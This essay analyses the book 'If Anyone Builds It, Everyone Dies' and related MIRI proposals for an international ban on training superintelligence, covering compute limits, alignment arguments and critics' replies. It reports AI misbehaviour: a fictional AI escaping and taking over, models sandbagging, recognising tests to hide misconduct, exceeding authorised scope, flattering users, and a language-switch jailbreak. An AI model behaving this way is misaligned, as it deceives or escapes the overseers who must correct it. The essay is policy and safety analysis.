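# The Case for a Worldwide Ban on Training Superintelligence in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

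## What the book says and the terms its argument needs

Little, Brown published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, on 16 September 2025. The book is about superintelligence (also called artificial superintelligence, or ASI), meaning AI substantially better than humans at all mental tasks. Nobody has built such a system yet. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds one with present methods, everyone on Earth will die, and they call for a worldwide ban on the work that leads to superintelligence.

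Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has studied the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s. Soares is its president and, according to the publisher, previously worked at Microsoft and Google. The first part of their book makes the general argument that engineers grow AI systems through training without understanding what results, so they cannot choose the goals a system ends up with, and that humanity would lose a conflict with something far more intelligent than itself. The second part is a fictional story in which an AI named Sable escapes its makers and takes over the world. The third part discusses what people should do about it. According to The Decoder's article *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, Yudkowsky told the New York Times that he would call the book a success if it helped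 bring about an effective treaty shutting AI down, and that anything less would be a "sad little consolation prize".

The proposal is older than the book. In March 2023 the signatories of an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's newly released GPT-4. Yudkowsky did not sign, and in an article for TIME on 29 March 2023 he explained that the request did not go far enough. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, a ceiling on computing power that would come down as training methods improved, and a record of every AI chip sold, with force as the last resort against a country that did not join. The book would also ban research into better training methods.

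### The book, the supplement and the MIRI report

Three texts now set out the proposal, and they differ in detail and in standing. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025), lists the measures in the book's last part. Leading countries would sign a treaty against further AI progress. An agency would inspect every large collection of AI chips, and people without a licence could keep only a few. The parties would outlaw research that makes training cheaper and enforce the ban on other states with the usual tools of arms control, up to military strikes. Yudkowsky and Soares expect these measures to last for decades.

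Most of the detail is in the book's official online supplement, which has answers and longer discussions for nearly every chapter. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Resources for Introduction* that they wrote the book to stand on its own and moved the background to the supplement. One page, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, contains the draft treaty, with commentary and historical precedents for each article. The drafters say there that they are not policymakers and not well versed in international law. They call their numerical limits best guesses that need further study, and they expect that states would in practice divide the contents among several treaties. On a companion page, *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, they ask readers not to treat the ideas as confident or authoritative. The numbers in the draft treaty are therefore initial proposals rather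 than measurements of what is safe.

The third text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), came two months later and sets out a full agreement of its own. Its four authors belong to MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which works on how states could limit AI and check that others do the same. The report runs to more than fifty pages with its appendices. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 gives a short, informal account of it, and a sixteen-page version appeared on 15 July 2026 in the conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI).

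The MIRI report and the draft treaty differ most over who is in charge. The draft treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency, in which every party has a vote and a council of fifteen makes the main decisions. In the MIRI report, Scher and colleagues instead propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which would at first be the only two countries on its council. The two texts agree on the main technical limits, but this is weak evidence that the limits are right, since Yudkowsky and Soares had help from the same Technical Governance Team with their proposals.

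### The argument in order

The case for a ban comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. A superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.
2. Researchers will not solve alignment before someone builds a superintelligence. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend, reliably, including in situations it was not trained on.
3. Nobody can tell in advance which step in AI development will be the fatal one.
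4. A single builder, anywhere, is enough to endanger everyone.
5. Therefore everyone must stop, and must do so well before reaching superintelligence.

The claim about extinction is the authors' premise and takes up most of the book. The policy questions that follow arise for any reader who accepts it, even without certainty. Scher and colleagues quote the book's central sentence on their first page, but they base their proposal on a weaker claim. They write that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%, and they argue that governments should not accept even that risk. More people can accept this weaker premise, but it changes the argument. If extinction were certain, no harm from a ban could outweigh it, but at 10% the ban's harms count too, and so does the chance that the ban itself goes wrong.

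Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "present methods" and do not say that humans could never build a superintelligence and survive. Their premise about alignment rules out surviving one for now. It also determines how long the ban should last, since a real solution to alignment would remove the reason for it. Scher and colleagues accordingly describe a halt that continues until people can build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades.

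The premise that nobody knows which step would be fatal explains why the proposed ban would also stop so much ordinary AI research. If experts knew where the danger began, countries could build up to that point and halt. *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?* compares the brains of chimpanzees and humans, which are much alike except that the human brain is about four times larger. It argues that an observer looking only at the brains could hardly have told which species would reach the moon. Another page of the supplement uses the example of nuclear fission. A chain reaction dies out when each neutron yields fewer than one new neutron and grows explosively when each yields more than one, even though that number rises smoothly.

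These comparisons show that a smooth increase can hide a sharp change, but not that AI training contains one. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) objects that the book never makes clear why it expects a clean break between AIs weak enough to study and the first AI strong enough to be fatal. The premise can survive this objection as a more modest claim about what developers don't know. The book has a better argument for this version, which is that developers cannot predict a new system's specific abilities before they run it. The case against relying on tests and licences depends on this premise, and so does the choice of a very low limit on training.

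The draft treaty defines superintelligence as any AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test a finished system for that ability, so the treaty presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond its limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence. In practice, the limits determine what is restricted, and the definition mostly gives the reason for them.

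The ban has to be worldwide because of the premise that a single builder anywhere is enough to kill everyone. Otherwise, a country could protect its own people by stopping at home. Supporters of a ban therefore have to win over every capable government and decide what to do about a nonsignatory (a country that has not joined). Yudkowsky and Soares think the same premise makes agreement possible. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* they argue that a government that understood the danger would have no reason to race, because a superintelligence would kill its people too, whoever had built it. That holds only if the government also accepts the premise about alignment. A leader who believes his own engineers can control the result will see a strategic asset, and Yudkowsky and Soares name this as the most likely way for a country to end up breaking the ban.

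Kraus's three open questions, which concern the first three premises, are whether a misaligned AI would overpower humanity, how hard alignment is, and what happens before the first superhuman system arrives. A successful objection on any of them weakens the conclusion, but a smaller or later ban might still be worthwhile.

None of the premises shows that a ban could work. For that, the book relies on the fact that building AI currently takes an enormous amount of computing on chips that very few companies can make.

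### How engineers make a model

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed pattern of arithmetic that uses them. When someone types a sentence into a language model, the computer turns the text into numbers, combines these with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It picks one fragment, adds it to the text and starts again. Before training, the weights are random and the output is useless.

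Training gives the weights their values. For a large language model, engineers collect trillions of words and have the computer predict how passages continue. The software works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have made the correct continuation more likely, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. If L is the size of the error and w is one weight, the new value is w − η × ∂L/∂w, where ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight and η sets the size of the step. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes an automated process that repeats such adjustments billions of times. For the largest models this takes months. Yudkowsky and Soares call AI systems "grown, not crafted" because nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand or can work it out from the finished weights.

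Pre-training is the first large training run, in which a model learns general patterns in the data. Post-training is any training after that. It may use examples of good answers, or reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's attempts at a task and shifts its weights towards whatever scored well. The draft treaty defines a training run as any computation that adjusts an AI's weights, so both stages count. It also classes all new training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training, which has the stricter limit. Otherwise a developer could keep improving a powerful older model under the looser pre-training limit.

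Inference means running the finished model to get answers or actions from it, without changing its weights. It needs much less hardware than training. The distinction helps the book's case in one respect, because a ban on training can leave existing chatbots in service. Control also has to come early, because once a dangerous model exists, people can copy its weights like any other file and may not need many chips to run it.

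### Counting computing power

Progress in AI comes from more computing, better algorithms and data. MIRI proposes controlling AI mainly through hardware because chips are physical objects that must be made and bought, while algorithms and data spread as easily as any other information. An AI chip is a processor built mainly for training and running AI. The usual example is the H100 from the American company Nvidia, which cost around $30,000 in mid-2025 and uses about as much electricity as an average American home. The largest data centres in 2025 held hundreds of thousands of such chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. The authors argue that governments could find data centres this large and monitor so few suppliers.

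To set its limits, the draft treaty measures the size of a training run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with decimals. Computers can store such numbers with more or fewer digits, and an operation on shorter numbers takes less work. The treaty uses a 16-bit format, FP16, as its standard. It counts either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number of FP16 operations, whichever is higher. This rule seems meant to stop a developer from lowering its count by switching formats.

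The H100-equivalent measures speed instead: it is the computing power of one H100, which the draft treaty sets at 990 trillion FP16 operations a second. The drafters also express it as 15,840 units of "total processing performance", which is the speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the 16 bits of the format. Any linked or co-located set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents is a covered chip cluster, which its owner must declare and open to monitoring. (The book itself mentions a lower figure, eight, as clearly safe.)

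The size of a training run in FLOP equals the number of chips, times the speed of each chip, times the fraction of that speed the chips actually reach, times the running time in seconds. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A run of that size would take 10,000 H100s a little under five days at full speed, or a little over nine at half speed. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need eight years. An inspector who knows how many chips a site holds can therefore calculate the most training it could have done in a given period, before looking at what the chips did. The draft treaty's prohibition begins at 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the estimate for R1.

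FLOP are a weak unit for a limit because they measure the computation used to train a model and are a poor guide to what it can do. As algorithms and data improve, the same number of FLOP produces a more capable system, so a fixed limit becomes more permissive every year. Scher and colleagues expect that models trained at their limit when an agreement takes effect will be more capable, "potentially much more", than models of that size in 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think a ban on building new models would stop this trend. They warn in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own* that people could still study existing models, learn something about how intelligence works, and use it to invent algorithms efficient enough to escape the monitoring.

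## Can alignment be solved before superintelligence is built?

Yudkowsky and Soares would like humanity to build superintelligence one day. They expect that researchers could learn to control it if they could fail many times and correct the design, as earlier engineers did when learning to fly. Chapters 10 and 11 of the book argue that this method is not available, because nobody would survive the first serious failure to correct it. In *A Cursed Problem*, the supplement's page for chapter 10, they count an AI as a success if it reliably does useful work without causing a catastrophe, even if it lacks perfect human values.

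### The first-try argument

Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development at the point where a system becomes able to kill everyone. Before that point, engineers can test a system, discover that its goals are wrong and retrain it, because it is too weak to stop them. After that point, the system must never try to kill everyone, since it would succeed. Engineers can therefore experiment only on systems that are too weak to kill everyone, but their method has to work the first time they use it on one that is strong enough. A misaligned superintelligence could copy itself off its developers' computers and spread across the internet, and then nobody could switch it off or retrain it.

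Much depends on how well lessons from weak AI systems carry over to strong ones. The argument requires only that nobody can count on this. Rob Bensinger of MIRI illustrates the problem in his reply to the philosopher William MacAskill's critical review of the book. Suppose a ruler guards against a coup by giving his general only one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but at some size a coup becomes possible, and the general's loyalty up to that day is weak evidence of what he will do afterwards. If the ruler could read the general's mind and found him wondering whether a coup would succeed yet, the ruler could try to train the thought out of him. But he could not test in advance whether the training would still work once the general had enough soldiers.

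As an AI becomes more powerful, its thinking changes too. Max Harms, in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, another reply from a member of MIRI's staff, points out that a weak AI has no use for plans to take over the world and may never form any. The first dangerous system could then also be the first to put much effort into scheming. Harms does not claim that this will happen, and his case does not depend on it. The supplement discusses a further problem with tests in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* Researchers can sometimes induce current models to try to kill their operators in controlled experiments, but nobody can tell how much of this is role-play. Models are also starting to recognise when they are being tested, and may behave well only during the test.

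Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, argues in his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book that detecting misalignment early and shutting the system down would provide a second chance only if the detection scheme worked on the first try. He is torn about this argument because extra layers of protection ought to add some safety, though he would not want to bet on them at such high stakes. His doubt about the argument is reasonable, since three independent safeguards that each failed one time in ten would all fail together one time in a thousand. But this calculation breaks down if the system is looking for a way past all three at once, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect a misaligned superintelligence to do.

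### Space probes, reactors and computer security

Space probes are one of three engineering examples the book uses to support this argument. Engineers can only approximate the conditions of a Mars landing on Earth, so some defects appear after launch, when nobody can reach the probe. This seems to have happened to the Mars Polar Lander, which cost more than a hundred million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares use such cases to show that competent people with good theories still fail when they cannot test in the real environment, although a space agency can at least pay for another probe.

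A self-amplifying reaction in a nuclear reactor can escalate faster than its operators can respond, and a fairly small change can separate a working reactor from a runaway one. "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" predicts similar speed and narrow margins for an AI that escapes containment. Unlike nuclear engineers, AI developers don't know exactly where the danger begins.

In computer security, a defence also has to hold in every unusual case that an intelligent attacker might find. With a superintelligence, the attacker could be the system that the defence is supposed to contain. The book gives a small example of how defences can miss such cases. In late 2022 companies trained their language models, in English, to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users were still getting round the refusals by asking in Portuguese. The training had suppressed the answer in the situations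 it covered but had not removed the knowledge from the models.

Kraus accepts that such comparisons are informative but doubts that they establish how hard alignment is. The supplement acknowledges that some comparisons make alignment look easier, but responds that a superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, could copy and improve itself. Kraus observes that this is another analogy, and that a critic could reply with one of their own: nuclear weapons developed out of lethal explosives, while the precursors of superintelligence have so far mostly been harmless chat assistants. He has a point. The engineering cases show ways a project can fail and are a good reason to doubt anyone who expects alignment to be easy, but they don't establish how likely failure is.

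### Alchemy before chemistry

In Chapter 11, Yudkowsky and Soares compare work on AI alignment to alchemy before chemistry was a science. If many alchemists in the year 1100 had proposed half a dozen plans for turning lead into gold, none would have worked, and having six plans would not have improved the odds. Similarly, they argue, the existence of several safety plans at AI companies is no reason to think that one of them must succeed.

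The supplement uses the Titan submersible to explain the difference between an immature field and a mature one. OceanGate used the Titan to take paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic, and answered doubts about its carbon-fibre hull by pointing to the sensors that monitored it. In January 2018 the company's director of marine operations warned that a hull could fail within milliseconds, too fast for monitoring to help, and OceanGate fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the instruments recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company recognised an emergency. The Titan made a few more deep dives without trouble, and in June 2023 it imploded and killed everyone aboard.

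OceanGate had the measurement but no theory for identifying dangerous readings. According to *Won't there be early warnings*, a mature science of AI would have theories of how a system's drives shift as it becomes more intelligent, and researchers would know which parts of its thinking to monitor and what each signal meant. Engineers also understand hulls much better than they understand AI. Experts predicted the Titan's failure and identified its cause from the wreckage. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even if humanity could go back to the week before an AI catastrophe, experts would still not know what the AI had been thinking.

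Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review in the magazine Asterisk, disputes the book's history of alchemy, arguing that real alchemical texts were painfully specific about procedure and that Isaac Newton wrote about alchemy much as he wrote about physics. In a later exchange with Harms, she added that alchemists were no more hubristic than other scholars of their time and sounded nothing like Elon Musk or Sam Altman. Harms takes the comparison to be about knowledge, in that the alchemists knew many specific processes but lacked the general principles behind them. On that reading, the book's point holds even if its portrait of alchemists is unfair. The comparison still doesn't show how long it will take to find the missing principles for AI.

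### What the companies plan to do

Interpretability, the study of what a model's weights compute, is the plan with the most research behind it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues for it in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). A single artificial neuron usually responds to several unrelated concepts, but researchers can use sparse autoencoders to find combinations of neurons, called features, that each correspond to one recognisable concept. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more.

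Researchers can follow some of a model's reasoning by tracing which features activate which others. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates the one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce Austin. Anthropic also ran an exercise in which one team deliberately introduced a fault into a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

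Amodei hopes to turn these methods into a kind of medical scan that detects lying, power-seeking and other faults, so that developers can scan a model, treat it and scan it again. He would bet strongly that the scan will be reliable within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal is to detect most model problems by 2027. He also wrote that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He therefore describes a race between understanding models and making them more intelligent, and admits that understanding might not come first.

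Yudkowsky and Soares admire interpretability researchers, but they object that seeing a problem is different from being able to fix it. In the supplement's example, a young AI announces that it will betray its makers when it is stronger, and the company trains it until it stops saying so, without removing the underlying tendency. Amodei's second scan is meant to catch this. But if developers keep adjusting a model until the scan comes back clean, they may be selecting for faults that the scan misses. Detecting most problems would be a great improvement on the present situation, but it would not be enough if, as the book argues, alignment must work on the first try.

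AI companies usually try to align their models by training them to behave well, and Yudkowsky and Soares reject every version of this method on similar grounds. The supplement *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* discusses Musk's proposal for an AI that seeks truth above all. His company xAI instructed its Grok model not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, and Grok went on to call itself "MechaHitler" and make antisemitic accusations. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody knows how to put an exact desire into an AI. They add that a superintelligence that cared only about truth would still be lethal, because keeping humans happy and free is not an efficient way to produce truth.

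They raise the same objection to the researcher Yann LeCun's proposal for submissive AI with built-in guardrails, and to the general practice of making chatbots friendly. Training selects for friendly behaviour in situations like those it covers, but whatever produces that behaviour may produce something else when the AI has new options. Human ancestors ate fairly healthily on the savannah, but the same appetites lead people to eat badly now that shops sell Oreos.

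Collier finds this use of the evidence selective. The book cites Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that became jealous and hostile towards a journalist in 2023, without mentioning that developers have since made such behaviour very rare, even though ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users when she wrote. She adds that models absorb human values from the human writing they learn from, and that their misbehaviour has so far had understandable causes. Chatbots flatter users, for instance, because flattery keeps them coming back. She agrees with the book, however, that the techniques that corrected Sydney's behaviour may not work on far more capable systems. Bensinger of MIRI likewise argues that a weak AI that behaves well enough to keep its users has not met the standard that a superintelligence would have to meet.

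### Having AI do the alignment research

In 2023 OpenAI set up a programme called superalignment, whose central idea was to have AI systems do the alignment research that humans could not. OpenAI has since disbanded the team, but one of the people behind it moved to Anthropic, where automating alignment research is now a central part of the strategy. This plan matters more than the others to the argument about time, because if it worked, alignment research could speed up along with everything else.

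Yudkowsky and Soares give two objections to using AI to solve alignment. The main one is that alignment requires a new understanding of how intelligence works, on which human scientists have made little progress in seventy years. An AI able to supply it would already be intelligent enough to deceive its makers, so they would need to solve alignment before they could trust its answer. The other objection is that people could not tell a right answer from a wrong one. If developers keep sending proposals back to the AI until they can find no more flaws, they may end up with one too complicated for them to judge.

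The objection about checking is strong for a complete theory of alignment but weaker for its parts. A mathematician can often verify a proof she could not have found, and programmers can test code that someone else wrote. The decisive test in alignment is how a superintelligence behaves, and nobody can observe that before one is built. Researchers could still check many smaller contributions, such as a better method for finding hidden faults in today's models.

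Bensinger expects humans and AIs below superhuman level to make "basically" no progress on alignment if companies race ahead. If companies asked slightly superhuman AIs for help, he thinks the AIs might admit that they are stumped, visibly get nowhere, confidently lead people in the wrong direction, or work against them. His list omits the case that Kraus considers hard to rule out, in which near-future systems are capable enough to contribute useful ideas and well enough aligned not to murder anyone.

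Scher and colleagues offer two arguments of their own in the MIRI report, and state them more cautiously. First, early systems with human-level abilities may be unable to solve the problem quickly, while more capable systems would have a better chance but also bring a greater risk of catastrophe. Second, the plan works only if the early systems are themselves aligned, or if people can extract useful work from misaligned systems while keeping them under control. Scher and colleagues think each of these is unlikely on its face, and that it would be difficult to become justifiably confident of either. They grant that the plan might work if companies had a detailed version of it and acted with far more caution than they do now, but they still consider gambling on it irresponsible.

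### Evidence from 2026

Anthropic tested part of this plan in its August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers, which involved ten target failures and 28 human researchers. The choice of targets limits what any result can show about superintelligence, because researchers can assign an AI only failures they have already identified and can score its work only if they can recognise a repair. Success on all ten would be good evidence that AI can speed up the repair of known faults, and would count against Bensinger's prediction of almost no progress. It would not show that people could judge a solution for a system more intelligent than themselves. Failure would also be inconclusive, since later models might do better.

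Another safeguard is to read the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. A human or automated overseer can check it for signs of bad intentions, and monitorability is how well this works. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the monitorability of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had fallen. The book's fictional AI, Sable, escapes partly because it reasons in a form that its makers' tools can no longer follow, so the change is in the direction the authors feared. The fall shows that a more capable model can be harder to oversee than the one before, so a plan that depends on reading a model's reasoning cannot assume that the reasoning will stay readable. A fall in one model does not establish a trend or show that Astra was hiding anything, and developers might reverse it.

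Later that month OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Yudkowsky and Soares accuse AI companies of ignoring warning signs, but OpenAI acted on this one. The case also supports them, because one of the best-funded laboratories in the world had built a model that did not reliably follow its instructions. This model showed its fault during testing, so the result doesn't tell us what tests would reveal about a superintelligence with a reason to hide its faults.

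### Whether gradual progress gives more than one try

Like Kraus, Collier objects that the book never defends the sudden jump in ability that she thinks its first-try argument depends on. She argues that if AI progress is continuous, even if it is fast, each generation will resemble the last and developers will get more than one attempt. She notes that progress has so far followed fairly predictable trends. Yudkowsky once expected AI to go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but it has spent years in between.

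Harms replies that humanity would have only one chance even if the change were gradual. He imagines an asteroid on course for Earth, detected too late for more than one attempt to deflect it. Engineers' existing knowledge of spacecraft would help, but they would still have one chance, because a miss would kill everyone. Studying weaker AIs is likewise useful practice on an easier problem. If one of them tried to take over the world and failed, developers would learn something, but they would still have no experience with a system that could succeed. Bensinger adds that progress is gradual in the book's own disaster story, where the AI stays near human level until after humanity has lost control.

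In her reply to Harms, Collier dropped the claim that the book needs a runaway intelligence explosion and made a more precise objection. Harms assumes that a misaligned superintelligence can take over the world, but Collier expects a wide range of systems that exceed human experts and still cannot, because taking over the world takes more than intelligence. Biologists she consulted doubted that an AI could design the weapons in the book's story without many slow real-world experiments. With systems in that range, the outcome depends on how people and other AIs respond, and developers could learn from systems that are dangerous but not fatal.

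This weakens the first-try argument but doesn't remove it. Some system would still be the first that could win against humanity, and developers could not fully rehearse for it. But a long period of near misses would make the last step smaller and its failures more familiar, so developers should have a better chance of getting it right than if the change came overnight. How much better depends on how closely the last system before the threshold resembles the first one after it, which neither side can measure yet.

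MacAskill bases a positive plan on the same period. He thinks it is misleading to ask whether humans can align a strong superintelligence, because they would first align systems somewhat below human level, then work with those systems to align human-level ones, and so on upwards. Each stage could draw on vast amounts of AI labour. He puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%, which he considers high, and favours pursuing many technical and political measures at once, including ways to slow development at the critical time.

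Bensinger answers that nobody should stake the world on smooth progress. In 2018 Paul Christiano, who did most to popularise the expectation of gradual change, put the probability of abrupt change at 30%. In 2022 he wrote that he might raise this to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, and he lost. Bensinger also doubts that gradual change would help much, and compares it to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. The lost bet is a fair reason to be cautious about expecting smooth progress, but in his cliff comparison Bensinger assumes that alignment research would fail in the extra time, which is the point in dispute.

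Bensinger and Harms both insist that critics misstate the book's view, which is that current research is insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill accepts the correction but asks how anyone can be so confident that alignment work will be insufficient. That work would include research done with the help of human-level AI, and developers might gain extra time for it by keeping misaligned systems under control or making deals with them. He thinks the book does not show that, without a worldwide halt, none of this would make a meaningful difference.

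### Unsolved now, or impossible in time

Few people dispute that alignment is unsolved. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it had no way to steer or control a potentially superintelligent AI and that its current techniques would not scale to one. Amodei, who wants AI development to continue, calls it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such powerful systems work. Scher and colleagues note that even easier problems remain open. Users can still trick leading models into giving forbidden answers, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to their users despite their developers' best efforts. The 2026 evidence is consistent with this.

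The claim that researchers cannot solve alignment in time is a forecast, and it needs more support. It depends on when superintelligence arrives, how hard the problem is and how much AI can help with it, and the evidence settles none of these. The examples of the Titan and the alchemists show that people can work for a long time without the theory they need, but not that AI researchers will still lack it in ten years. Collier would agree that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, but she thinks the book fails to prove its stronger claim that everyone will certainly die. Scher and colleagues claim less than the book does, writing that developers are "not on track" and that success is far from guaranteed.

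*MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* notes that well-informed people hold confident and opposite views on how hard alignment is, and takes this as evidence that the field probably does not understand the core issues yet. Its author wants both more work on alignment and slower development. The disagreement is as much a reason to doubt the book's confidence as its critics', but the consequences of error differ, since mistaken confidence in a solution could be fatal, while mistaken doubt would mean losing the benefits of faster progress.

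The evidence therefore supports a more modest form of the book's premise, that nobody can show alignment will be solved before someone builds superintelligence. This is enough to make preventing superintelligence for now a serious option, but a ban still has to be compared with the measures MacAskill prefers, which might also reduce the risk. The same uncertainty affects how long a halt should last. Scher and colleagues grant that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. They want an agreement that could last much longer because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and because world leaders could still end the halt early if it turned out to be easier than feared.

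## Why the authors reject testing, licensing and company safety policies

Developers already test their models and publish policies on what they will do if the results are alarming, and legislators can add licences, compulsory audits and liability for harm. These measures may well reduce ordinary harms. Yudkowsky and Soares reject them as a way of preventing extinction because, on their premises, one failure anywhere would be enough to cause it.

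Yudkowsky (2026) contrasts AI with coal in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. Blocking one coal-fired power station achieves a small part of the goal, because it leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. But he argues that shutting down 5% of AI research would only slightly postpone the same AI disaster.

### Waiting for clearer evidence

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the simplest alternative to an early ban, which is to let development continue and stop when the danger is plain. They argue that nobody knows where the fatal threshold lies. In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?* they compare humanity to someone sprinting towards a cliff edge in darkness and fog. They think developers could lose control once AI can automate all of AI research, and that this could happen quietly inside one laboratory.

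*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* describes several ways a threshold could arise. Poor long-term memory or an inability to keep learning may be holding present systems back, and fixing either might bring a sudden jump in ability. AIs that can build smarter AIs would create a feedback loop. The next big step may also need a new architecture and another decade of research. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know which of these is right, so they cannot say how near the threshold is.

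Their comparison of human and chimpanzee brains, which differ in size by a factor of three or four, is a weak guide to when AI might escape control. By their figures, one of which is an unofficial estimate, language models grew about a thousandfold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That is roughly five fourfold increases, and none led to a loss of control. The next one still might, but size alone evidently does not show where the threshold for losing control is.

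Scher and colleagues add practical reasons for stopping early that hold even if progress is smooth. Once a dangerous model exists, governments must control how people run models as well as how they train them, which takes far more intrusive monitoring. A model that can do much of the work of AI research could also find algorithms that make up for limits on hardware. Meanwhile, AI chips spread to more places, and states that come to see superintelligence as a strategic prize may start to build secret facilities. A government that waits for better evidence may therefore be unable to enforce a ban by the time the evidence supports one.

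The argument shows that decisive evidence might come too late, but not how early action must begin. A reader who thinks superintelligence is decades away could accept the argument and still prefer to wait a few years.

### Capability tests

A capability test gives a model a task, such as finding a weakness in a program, and records whether it succeeds. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, explain that a success proves the model can do at least that much. A failure proves much less, because the testers may not have found the best way to draw the ability out. Both worked at MIRI, and Barnett later co-wrote the MIRI report, so their paper is not independent support for the book, but its main example is easy to check. In one standard test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. When researchers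 on another project, Naptime, gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them when it had several.

To prevent extinction, tests would have to show what a model cannot do and give developers warning about the next model before anyone trains it. Companies try to get this warning by testing for precursor capabilities, which are easier skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Finding an easier skill is supposed to give the company time to add safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the gap between the easier and the dangerous skills may be smaller than the interval between tests, or that a single improvement may bring both at once. Frequent testing helps in the first case but not the second.

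Testing is hardest when the danger comes from the AI itself. To assess the risk from criminals, testers need only be better than the criminals at getting dangerous help out of a model, which Barnett and Thiergart think is possible in principle if nobody steals the weights. But a misaligned AI may be better at using its own abilities than any tester is at eliciting them, and it may deliberately do badly on the test, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers can train a model on examples to force out abilities that humans already have, but they have no examples of attacks that no human has thought of. They can also set up a situation in which the model could apparently do harm unobserved. Misbehavior would reveal a problem, but good behavior could mean either that the model is safe or that it recognized the test.

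AI models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, the rate at which models did so rose from 2% to 20.6%. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in Import AI's *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) that signs of situational awareness had jumped in the company's Sonnet 4.5 model, which sometimes seemed to act as though it knew it was a tool. By April 2026 Yudkowsky was writing that the latest AIs are usually aware of tests and may try to hide misconduct from an evaluator. This is a stronger claim than the 2025 experiment supports, although it concerns newer models. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently, but testers can no longer assume that good behaviour in a test predicts good behaviour elsewhere.

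Tests can also become too easy. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, stated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An upper limit on ability is hardest to establish for the strongest models, which are the ones that matter here.

The problem is less serious for weak systems. A model that fails every part of a task by a wide margin probably cannot do the whole task, so even an imperfect test can rule out a takeover by GPT-2. Barnett and Thiergart worry more about systems that narrowly fail, since these might learn the missing skill while working on the task. They also think test results can help persuade governments and trigger agreed restrictions. In their view, a test can show the latest point at which people must act, but waiting until then would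 be a mistake.

### Licences

Under a licensing system, a company would need official approval before it trained or released a powerful model. This could prevent extinction only if the officials knew which designs were safe. Scher and colleagues write that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI. By contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares describe in *Will there be warning shots?* how the US Federal Aviation Administration investigates every crash in enough detail to keep fatal accidents below one per twenty million flight hours. The developers of language models cannot trace faults in this way. In August 2025 they had still not eliminated flattery of users, months after several widely reported cases that ended in psychosis or suicide.

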